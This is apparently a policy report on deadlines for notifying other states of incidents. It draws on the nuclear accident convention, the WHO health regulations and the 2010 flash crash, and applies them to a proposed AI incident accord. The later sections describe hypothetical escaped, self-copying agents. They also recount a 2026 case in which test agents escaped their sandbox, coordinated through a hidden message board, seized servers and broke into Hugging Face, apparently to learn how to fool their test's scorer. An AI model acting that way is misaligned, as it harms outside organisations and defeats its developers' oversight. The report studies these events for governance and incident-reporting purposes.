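The updates went less well. Within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, was asking for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to press for it. Japan rated the accident at level 4 on the international seven-point scale on 12 March, at level 5 on 18 March and at level 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. Some of this was honest revision, which the convention's phrase "as then available" allows for. On 4 April, however, the operator began to pour about 10,000 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea to make room for more heavily contaminated water, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Japan chose when to release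 the water, so it could have told its neighbours in advance. The convention's phrase "at appropriate intervals" does not clearly cover a planned action that changes the risk. An AI accord could cover such actions explicitly, for instance by requiring notice before a firm deliberately shuts down a service or lures an escaped agent onto other machines.

### An AI incident that spreads for days

If the agent in the invented case had copied itself to rented servers and the copies had kept spreading for six days, most items on the convention's list would have a counterpart in that incident.

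| Convention | Counterpart for a spreading agent | Available on the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature | When the agent left its test environment and what it is doing | Mostly |
| Facility involved | The firm and the model | Yes, after recognition |
| Assumed or established cause | How the agent got out | As a guess |
| Make-up and quantity of the release | Number of copies, their tools, the passwords they hold | In part |
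| Results of monitoring | Addresses the copies have contacted | In part |
| Protective measures | Accounts closed, addresses blocked, hosts warned | Yes |
| Weather, and predicted behaviour of the release | Where the copies will go next | Hardly |

This structure would also work well for AI incidents. A short first notice would have let country B start looking for the copies on the first day, and updates would have given it the new addresses it needed each day after that. The interval between updates should be shorter than the time the agent needs to reach a new set of machines, or the addresses will be out of date before the next update.

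The comparison fails in the last row of the table. Wind carries a radioactive cloud, and meteorologists can forecast the wind for a few days, so a state can work out which countries "may be" affected. An agent moves to whatever machines it can reach, and distance hardly matters. In an accord between two countries, each would know whom to notify, but the "may be" affected trigger would be too wide, because almost any agent with internet access may reach the other country. The accord would need a further condition, such as evidence that the agent has left the firm's control.

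A more important difference is that other states can measure a radiation release from outside. Swedish researchers used one air filter and a weather map to identify the country responsible about six hours after the first alarm. Moscow acknowledged the accident roughly six hours later, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. A state cannot conceal a large release for long because its neighbours will detect it. The victims of an AI agent can see hostile traffic, but it may come from servers that the agent has rented in a third country, and it may not identify the firm or the model. A state that should report an AI incident is therefore at less risk of exposure if it stays silent than the Soviet Union was in 1986, and the affected state depends more on being told. An accord would have to compensate by strictly requiring states to answer questions and requiring firms to keep the logs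 that governments need to answer them.

It is also harder to tell when an incident with a spreading AI agent is over. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, and the Swedish authorities could test the grass until it was safe, which in the last region was on 25 June. No such test can show that every copy of an agent is gone. A copy may sit unused on a forgotten server and start again months later, so the final report can state only how long the firm has searched without finding one.

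## Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule of the International Health Regulations

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at a known minute, so anyone can work out how late the Soviet announcement came. But a disease outbreak usually begins with an infection that nobody notices, and doctors may treat several patients before they suspect a connection. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, can still set deadlines in hours because each deadline runs from something officials do or receive, such as a finished assessment or a question from abroad, rather than from the start of the outbreak.

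The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers the regulations. Its member states had been redrafting them for a decade when SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread across borders in 2003 and pushed them to finish. They agreed on the new text in 2005 and it took effect in 2007, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a commission that reviewed the handling of COVID-19.

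### Steps and deadlines

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), every state must be able to detect "disease or death above expected levels for the particular time and place". Health workers compare what they see with what is normal, so they can detect an outbreak without identifying its first case. The same method could reveal a gradual rise in AI failures. Health workers report anything unusual to the next level up, which passes urgent events to the national authorities. Those authorities assess each event and notify WHO if it may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a joint response.

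| Duty | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Local health workers report an unusual event | Immediately | Detection |
| National authorities assess an urgent event | 48 hours | Arrival of the report |
| The state notifies WHO | 24 hours | End of the assessment |
| The state sends further information | "Timely", no fixed interval | Notification |
| The state consults WHO on an event it need not notify | "In a timely manner" | No fixed point |
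| The state reports evidence of a risk in another country | 24 hours, as far as practicable | Receipt of the evidence |
| The state answers a request to verify a report | 24 hours | The request |

A state can therefore take up to 72 hours to notify WHO after an urgent report reaches the capital. After notifying, it must keep sending WHO information such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect the spread of the disease.

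The duty to consult applies when officials know that something is odd but not what it is. Even if they have too little information to complete the assessment, the state "should" keep WHO advised. The closest provision in the 1971 agreement was a clause saying that a government "may" speak.

When WHO hears of an outbreak from a source other than the state concerned, it must ask that state to verify the report. Within 24 hours, the state must send a first reply or acknowledgement and must also send whatever public health information it has available. This duty to answer is firmer than any in the nuclear agreements. The 1976 code messages required an urgent answer and the 1986 convention a prompt one, but neither set a time limit in hours.

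States send their notices to WHO, which generally may not share the contents with other states until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming that the disease is spreading internationally. A government can therefore report a suspicion early without immediately alarming its trading partners. A two-party AI accord would have no such intermediary. Washington and Beijing would send every tentative notice directly to each other, so both would have more reason to wait until they were sure.

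### The four questions

Officials decide whether to notify by working through a decision instrument, a flow chart annexed to the regulations. WHO's *Reporting events* lists its four questions:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come unexpectedly?
- Does it carry a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Could it well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

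A state must notify WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. It must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio, SARS and any new subtype of influenza, without going through the questions.

None of the questions is about the cause, and a state can answer yes to two of them before anyone has died. In the invented case of the hospital servers, the firm took 30 hours after its first alert to trace the traffic to its own agent. If it had asked similar questions when the alert came, it could have answered that the traffic was unexpected and was reaching another country. Those two answers would have been enough for a report, even though the firm had not yet identified the agent and did not know what harm had been done.

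Words like "serious" and "significant" are open to interpretation, and a government that wants to answer no can often justify it. Judging whether an event is "unusual" also requires a record of what is usual. Health ministries have decades of figures on seasonal pneumonia, but AI firms have only short records of how their agents misbehave in tests, and the agents change every few months. For now, an official could defend almost any answer about whether an AI incident is unusual.

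### Wuhan, from 30 December 2019 to 5 January 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, China, sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. Clinicians had noticed clusters of cases in the second half of the month, and sequencing had already suggested a SARS-like coronavirus, according to the Independent Panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021).

A Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices the next morning, and WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the press coverage and emailed WHO to ask for more information. WHO's system for scanning open sources picked up a translated article on ProMED, an alert service for infectious diseases. WHO's office in China read a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission describing 27 cases. None of the three was a notification from the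 Chinese government under the regulations.

According to the timeline published by WHO (2020), its regional office asked China for information on 1 January, and its representative in Beijing repeated the request on 2 January. On 3 January WHO asked for verification under Article 10, which sets the 24-hour limit. The same day, Chinese officials briefed the Beijing office on 44 cases. On 5 January WHO alerted all governments.

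Whether China replied in time depends on which request started the 24-hour deadline. China answered the formal request the same day, but its answer came about a day late if the deadline ran from 1 January. Article 10 prescribes no form for a request, so a critic could argue for the earlier date, but WHO itself waited two days before invoking the provision that carried a deadline. An AI accord could avoid this problem by having the deadline run from any question sent through the channel.

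It is similarly unclear whether China met the deadline for notification. If the hospital notices reached the national authorities on the day Wuhan issued them, the assessment was due by 1 January and the notification by 2 January. If the news took a day to reach Beijing, both were due a day later, and the briefing of 3 January came just in time, assuming that a briefing counts as a notification. Under the regulations, the Chinese government was at worst about a day late, although the outbreak had been under way for weeks, because the deadlines did not cover the time before Wuhan's doctors and officials passed the news up.

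The news travelled faster outside official channels. By 1 January, both Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen incoming travellers, four days before WHO alerted all governments.

### After the first notice

The longer delays were in the updates. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January. A laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to a public database on 5 January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. WHO published its first protocol for a diagnostic test two days later, so releasing the sequence earlier might have given other countries a test about a week sooner. The next formal briefing after 3 January was on 11 January, and WHO received a more complete list of cases on 16 January.

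The most important missing fact was whether people were infecting each other. On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission, though it had told reporters the same day that limited transmission was possible. Chinese experts confirmed on national television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later. The 24-hour rule sets a deadline that WHO can show a state has missed, but updates only had to be "timely", so WHO could not name a day on which one became overdue.

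Some of the silence may have been deliberate. The Congressional Research Service chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020) notes gaps in what China shared early on and attempts by the authorities to discipline people who had published information about the outbreak. A shorter deadline does little if a government punishes the people who would have to supply the facts.

WHO was slow as well. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Several members wanted more information and complained that there was no level of warning short of an emergency. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, 30 days after WHO first heard of the outbreak. By then, 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases.

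The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It called the alert system too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and described the regulations as a "conservative instrument" that hinders rapid action more than it helps. The Panel pointed mainly to the rules on confidentiality and verification, which also make early reporting less risky for a state. Its companion volume described some of the duties to share information as "too vague".

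The Panel also thought that WHO could have told countries to assume transmission between people until the evidence showed otherwise. The equivalent for an escaped AI agent would be to assume that it has copied itself until the logs rule this out, and to warn the other government on that basis. A wrong assumption does little harm if the notice labels it as an assumption.

Faster notice would not have solved everything, because most governments did little even after the declaration. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Officials waited because it seemed less burdensome than acting. A government notified of an AI incident could also wait, particularly if nobody has decided beforehand how it should respond to the warning.

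### What the 2024 amendments changed

Member states amended the regulations in June 2024 but kept the central deadline. The marked-up text from the Council of the EU still requires notification "within 24 hours of assessment". The 24-hour limit for answering WHO also remains.

The most visible change is a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. It ranks above the existing emergency, so it does not provide the intermediate warning that committee members had wanted in January 2020. States must also designate a national authority to coordinate how they carry out the regulations, according to *World Health Assembly agreement reached* (2024), an announcement from PAHO, WHO's regional body for the Americas. The most important change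 for timing is that states "should", rather than "may", keep WHO advised of events they need not notify.

WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024 (WHO 2024). Amendments take effect twelve months after such a notice, so these applied to most states from 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

### How fast health authorities are in practice

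In July 2021, public health specialists proposed the 7-1-7 target, which a country can use to measure how quickly it detects, reports and responds to outbreaks. The country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete a set of early responses within seven days of notification. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, lists seven early responses, including an initial investigation and an analysis of how the disease is spreading.

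Two studies give a fair idea of how quickly countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, which researchers reviewed afterwards with staff from the health ministries and public health institutes. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events in Thailand that met the national criteria for a health threat from January 2024 to June 2025.

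| Step | Five countries, 41 events | Thailand, 1,435 events |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% (median 6 days, longest 157) | 85% (median 0 days) |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% (median 0 days, longest 24) | 73% (median 0 days) |
| Responded within 7 days | 49% | 83% (median 2 days) |

The Thai figures are the stronger evidence, because the five-country study used selected events and relied partly on the memory of institutions that had handled them. In both studies, notification usually happened on the day of detection, but more than a quarter of events missed the one-day limit. The longest delays in the five-country study were in detection, which took up to 157 days, while notification took at most 24 days.

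Only half of the Thai events met all three parts of the target, although no part was missed in more than 27 percent of them. The misses must therefore have been spread largely across different events. A process for reporting AI incidents would probably also be late fairly often overall, even if each step was late only occasionally.

For the diseases that Thailand classes as dangerous, staff notified 95 percent of events on time but detected only 71 percent on time. A list drawn up in advance seems to help people report a problem quickly once they have recognised it, but to help less with noticing it. None of the events in hotels, which made up 3 percent of the total (about 43 events), met the full target. Guests may leave before they fall ill, and hotels also have commercial reasons to avoid attention. The commercial explanation, if it is right, would apply to AI firms too.

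These studies measure how long notification takes within a country, which corresponds to the time a firm takes to tell its own government. They provide little evidence about whether a government then tells anyone else. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and report it up to the national level from its willingness to report it internationally, and 7-1-7 measures capacity.

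Unlike the regulations, the target counts from the emergence of the outbreak. Investigators work out that date afterwards, and they can be frank about it because a country that misses the target has broken no law. An AI accord could use the same division. Governments would record when each incident began and compare the intervals once a year, while binding deadlines would run from later events that an official can identify at the time.

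### A deadline for the assessment itself

The 24-hour period starts when a state finishes assessing an event, and that state decides when the assessment is finished. If this were the only limit, an official who expected an unwelcome result could keep ordering tests and delay the notice without missing the deadline. The 48-hour limit on the assessment is there to prevent this.

In the invented case, the firm called its government at 22:00 on Wednesday, and the agencies argued for 27 hours before concluding that they had to tell country B. The table shows when the notice would have been due under three versions of the rule, and what would have happened if the agencies had argued for two weeks.

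| Rule | Due after 27 hours of argument | Due after two weeks of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from the end of the assessment, with no limit on the assessment | Saturday 01:00 | Thursday 22:00 of the third week |
| The same, with the assessment due 48 hours after the firm's call | Saturday 01:00 | Saturday 22:00 of the first week |
| The same, with the assessment due 48 hours after the firm's first alert | Thursday 20:00 | Thursday 20:00 of the first week |

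The embassy delivered the notice at 06:00 on Friday, which was on time under the first two versions and ten hours late under the third. A time limit on the government's assessment would therefore have changed nothing in the case as it happened, but would have cut about twelve days from the worse case. Only the third version covers the time the firm spent working out what had happened, and it would need a law requiring firms to start their own assessment at the first alert.

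A simpler accord could replace the separate steps with one limit of 72 hours from the arrival of the firm's report. The latest permitted time for notice would be the same, but a government that understood the incident after an hour could wait another 71 hours to send it. Under the two-step rule, it would have to send notice within 24 hours of reaching that understanding. The two-step rule's advantage depends on honesty, since the other side cannot see when an assessment ended and a government could always claim to have needed the full 48 hours. If the final report had to give the times of the main decisions, an official hiding a delay would at least have to put a false time in writing.

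Domestic approvals can make it even less clear when the assessment ends. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol for its own officials, says that notification should take place within 24 hours of assessment "and following DHSC sign off", meaning approval by the health ministry. If the ministry is slow to approve, officials have to either miss the deadline or notify without approval. An accord should say that time spent on approvals counts toward the deadline.

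An AI accord also needs a rule for assessments that are unfinished at their deadline. In that case, the health regulations give the state only a weak duty to consult WHO. The regulations are stricter later, when WHO's director-general believes that an emergency exists and the affected state disagrees. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the formal procedure for a decision anyway. An AI accord could similarly treat an unfinished assessment as a finding that the incident must be reported, and require the state to send the other government a first notice marked as unconfirmed. Officials could then not delay the notice by prolonging the argument.

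Governments could still avoid reporting an incident by quickly deciding that it does not qualify. This is risky for a sudden incident, because the evidence will probably surface. For a slow-developing one, the decision may be honest on the second day and wrong by the tenth. A single assessment deadline helps in such cases only if new evidence reopens the question, with another 48 hours each time, or less if the AI agent is still active. An AI accord could keep the separate steps of assessment and notification but would need shorter deadlines, because a respiratory virus takes days to pass from one person to the next, while an AI agent that can rent servers may copy itself in minutes.

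## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes, largely because of trades that computers made with one another. The fall was too fast for any reporting deadline to help, even one much shorter than the 24 hours in the health regulations. The crash involved no duty between states, so it is evidence about speed and automatic controls, and only indirectly about notification.

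### The course of the crash

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The times and sizes below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

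The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Traders were already worried about Greek debt. By 14:30, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
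| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers had bought many of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
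| About 14:45 to 15:00 | Some individual shares collapse or soar |
| About 14:51 | The sale program ends |
| About 15:00 | Most prices are back to realistic levels |

The seller had set its program to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have appeared. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

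The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically, as designed, when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were data errors. Some staff feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. Many firms stopped trading. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level.

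Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Something similar could happen if an AI agent escaped and every network operator in the other country separately blocked all traffic from the agent's home country. Hospitals might then lose services the agent had never touched.

The absurd prices came from placeholder quotes, which dealers enter far from the market price to satisfy a rule that they must always offer to buy and sell. A government under a strict deadline could likewise comply by sending a notice that contains no useful information. An accord can guard against this by listing the facts that even a first notice must contain, as the 1986 nuclear convention does.

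### Five seconds to pause, years to explain

The five-second pause probably helped. The sale program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so after the pause, while prices were rising. That suggests the shortage of buyers mattered more than the sale itself, and a pause gives buyers time to return. But this is one episode, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

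No notice between people could have replaced the automatic halt. A message as fast as the five-minute hotline notice of the 1970s, sent when the steep fall began at 14:41, would have arrived at 14:46, about half a minute after E-Mini trading resumed.

Explaining the crash took much longer. The regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to the CFTC (2010), and their final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The final report was still incomplete. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader living in Britain, with manipulation that it said had contributed to the market conditions behind the crash. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016) announcement of the court's order against him.

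An AI accord should therefore require a state to correct its final report if new evidence points to a different cause. This matters most when the evidence implicates an outsider. A government that had accepted the explanation "our agent malfunctioned" would want to know, even five years later, that somebody had provoked the malfunction.

### Halting first and reporting afterwards

The regulators acted before they had an explanation for the crash. On 20 May 2010 the SEC's chair said that the agency was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares while its staff were still studying the causes. On 10 June the SEC approved five-minute pauses for S&P 500 shares whose price had moved 10 percent in five minutes.

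Price bands, which the exchanges call "limit up-limit down" (LULD), later replaced these pauses. The exchanges filed the plan in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The bands prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a share in a large company with an average price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, computers start a 15-second count. If nobody takes or withdraws the offer in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes this system.

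The regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. No such halt took effect on 6 May 2010 because the lowest threshold was then a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, according to an SEC notice on the old rules. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists the current thresholds, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists those for futures.

| Market | Threshold | Automatic response |
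|---|---|---|
| Shares of larger companies, above $3 | 5% from the five-minute average | 15-second count, then a five-minute pause |
| Most other shares above $3 | 10% from the average | The same |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% from the average | The same |
| Whole stock market | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% from the previous close | 15-minute halt if before 15:25 |
| Whole stock market | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
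| S&P 500 futures overnight | 3.5% within an hour | Two-minute pause |

The market-wide halt stopped trading on 9 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The price bands on single shares operate every day. In 2025 prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, and 10,763 of these led to a pause. The other 89 percent resolved within 15 seconds without intervention.

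AI firms could adopt the same order of events. They would set limits beforehand on what an agent may do, such as how many outside machines it may contact in a minute. Software would stop the agent at the limit, and people would investigate and report afterwards. A computer would also record the time of the stop to the second, which would give an accord a starting point that it otherwise lacks for a machine-speed incident. A 24-hour deadline could run from that moment, even if no one yet understood the incident. However, firms would have a reason to set loose limits, because the deadline would not begin unless an agent reached its limit.

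Trading is easier to halt than AI agents are. Every E-Mini trade passes through one exchange, which can stop them all. A developer can likewise stop an agent running on its own servers, but not a copy on a rented machine abroad. A misbehaving agent is also harder to detect, because no single number shows the problem the way a publicly visible price shows trouble in a market. And some of the harm an agent does, such as stealing a password, cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

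### What a notice can still do

Suppose the agent in the invented case had broken into the hospitals' systems and wiped their patient records in forty seconds, instead of probing them for days. The harm would be complete before anyone in country A had read the first alert. A notice could still affect several of country B's decisions.

The affected state's government would have to judge whether the intrusion was an attack. In 2010, traders who could not explain what they saw assumed something terrible might have happened, and officials looking at a dozen failed hospital systems would probably do the same. A message saying that the agent was a test system, that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that software had stopped it at 02:00:40 would give them another explanation. They might not believe it, but they would have it before they met to choose a response, and their own logs could partly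 confirm it.

A notice could also limit further damage. The crash spread from futures to individual shares within minutes. Similarly, an agent that has finished with one hospital may hold passwords for others, which country B could cancel if it knew about them. Other firms using the same model or the same faulty test setup could switch it off. For this purpose, the notice is urgent even after the first burst of harm.

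Explaining the cause can wait for the interim and final reports. The cause may be hard to establish, particularly if agents from both countries were involved. In the crash, the sale program and the high-frequency traders' programs each followed their own rules, and the damage came from their interaction. If an agent from each country fell into a similar loop, both firms might fail to recognise the incident as their own. Neither government would then have to notify the other if the deadline ran from recognition. An accord could prevent this by requiring notice whenever a firm's agent was active in the incident, regardless of fault.

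### Automatic alerts between states

If software can stop an agent within seconds, it could also alert the other country just as quickly. Proposals for a US–China channel tend to put people at both ends. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, for instance, is about how American officials can quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. An automatic alert would go further by having software send the first notice.

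Software at a firm in country A could stop an agent that has crossed a set limit, then send that country's government a short message in a fixed format. The message would give the time, the foreign addresses the agent contacted, the type of event and whether the agent is still running. The government's computer would check that the message is genuine and forward it to country B without waiting for approval. A computer in country B would display it to a duty officer and might add the agent's addresses to a list that hospitals and banks block.

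An automatic alert would remove almost all of the delay after detection, which was 82 hours in the invented case. Officials would also not have to choose between an embarrassing report and silence, because the alert would already have been sent. The agent's next target would benefit most, because a block list can protect a hospital from an agent that moves in seconds only if the addresses arrive just as fast.

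The main objection is that a false alert could set off a reaction. If American warning computers had sent Moscow automatic alerts during the false alarm of November 1979, Soviet officers would have learned that the United States believed it was under attack while American fighters were taking off. They would have had only a few minutes to decide what the alerts meant.

False alerts would also be common. If firms in country A ran a million agent tasks a day and their monitors wrongly flagged one task in a million, country B would receive about one false alert a day. If one agent escaped each year, only one alert in 366 would be true, and the duty officer would soon stop reading them. Sending an alert only if the warning sign persists, as with the markets' 15-second count, might partly solve this, but a 15-second wait would take up more than a third of a forty-second incident.

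A loop between the two systems would be worse. An alert from country A leads country B to block traffic and scan for intruders. Country A's monitors register the scanning as hostile and send another alert, which leads to more blocking. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has warned for years about a "flash war" of this kind between military systems. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers regulators had given stock markets. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described interactions so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation.

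*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) doubts that war "at machine speed" will come soon, joking that it is always ten years away. It adds that military organisations have meanwhile come to depend more on information systems and have had more trouble coordinating. This doubt may still be right for armies, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it a poor guide to computer networks.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania also takes the 2010 crash as a warning. It argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is some way to halt it on all sides at once, and that a person who steps in could even make matters worse. The market halt worked partly because it applied to every E-Mini trader at the same moment. A one-way alert informs one side but stops nothing on the other.

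The harm a false alert can do depends on what the receiving state connects to it. If the alert only blocks addresses and rings a duty officer's phone, a false one might cause a few hours of lost service, but if it feeds a system able to strike back, it could start a conflict. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* makes the related point that using military AI to respond to a crisis creates further chances for a system to fail or provoke an uncontrolled spiral. The sending state cannot see what the receiver has connected to the alert, so even if an accord forbade automatic retaliation, neither side could easily check that the other was complying.

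Some smaller safeguards don't depend on trust in the same way. Each alert could be labeled "unconfirmed" and expire automatically, and the sender could be required to have a named officer call within, say, 15 minutes to confirm or withdraw it. The two governments could also exchange test alerts, as the Pentagon and Moscow exchanged test messages on the hotline. An intruder could still forge alerts, for example to make country B block its own suppliers, and a genuine alert would still reveal to a rival's intelligence service which systems had just proved vulnerable.

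The call matters because people have a better record than automatic links in this role. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". It was published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that runs a crisis communication project called CATALINK. An officer who has never spoken to the other side will find it hard to judge whether a machine's alert is a mistake.

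## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and how long notice took

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The agents acted at machine speed, but the developers took days or months to tell anyone. The two best documented cases involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI notified the victim nine days after the break-in in one case and 83 days after it in the other.

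### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards could hack. It intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but the agents got around both limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

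Most of the times in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column counts from when the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Distance from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices around that time | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agent activity, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
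| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents bring down an internal server | 5 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action of the attack that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 2 days after |
| 13 to 15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 2 to 5 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | 5 days after |
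| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role in public | 10 days after |

The end time of the attack comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which skybrian quotes on a discussion site in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The detection date is less exact. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, used AI models to sort more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. It could not tell which model powered the agents.

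OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal research systems, so it did not point to Hugging Face either. Responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. In that time the agents took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, and one agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

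On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with another online service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of its own break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. Linking the agents to the break-in therefore depended on evidence that the two companies held separately. The public accounts do not make clear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it had the name by 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have identified the source up to four days earlier.

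From 16 to 21 July the public knew that AI agents had broken into a major platform but not whose agents they were. Both companies are based in the United States, so the uncertainty did no obvious diplomatic harm. If the agents had belonged to a firm in a rival country, a notice would have had to arrive within those five days to keep American officials from suspecting a deliberate attack.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

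The nine-day figure leaves out what OpenAI's staff had seen before 11 July. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had administrator control of that server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its manufacturer about the flaw the next day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

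According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team had noticed the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had also seen it. A deadline that starts when a firm recognises an incident has to specify whose recognition counts. If only senior leaders count, a firm gains time whenever its staff fail to report something to them.

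Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hacking tests are designed to produce hostile-looking behaviour, so staff on call can easily dismiss an alert about it. The events of 5 July are harder to excuse, because an agent that takes over its developer's server has plainly gone beyond its test.

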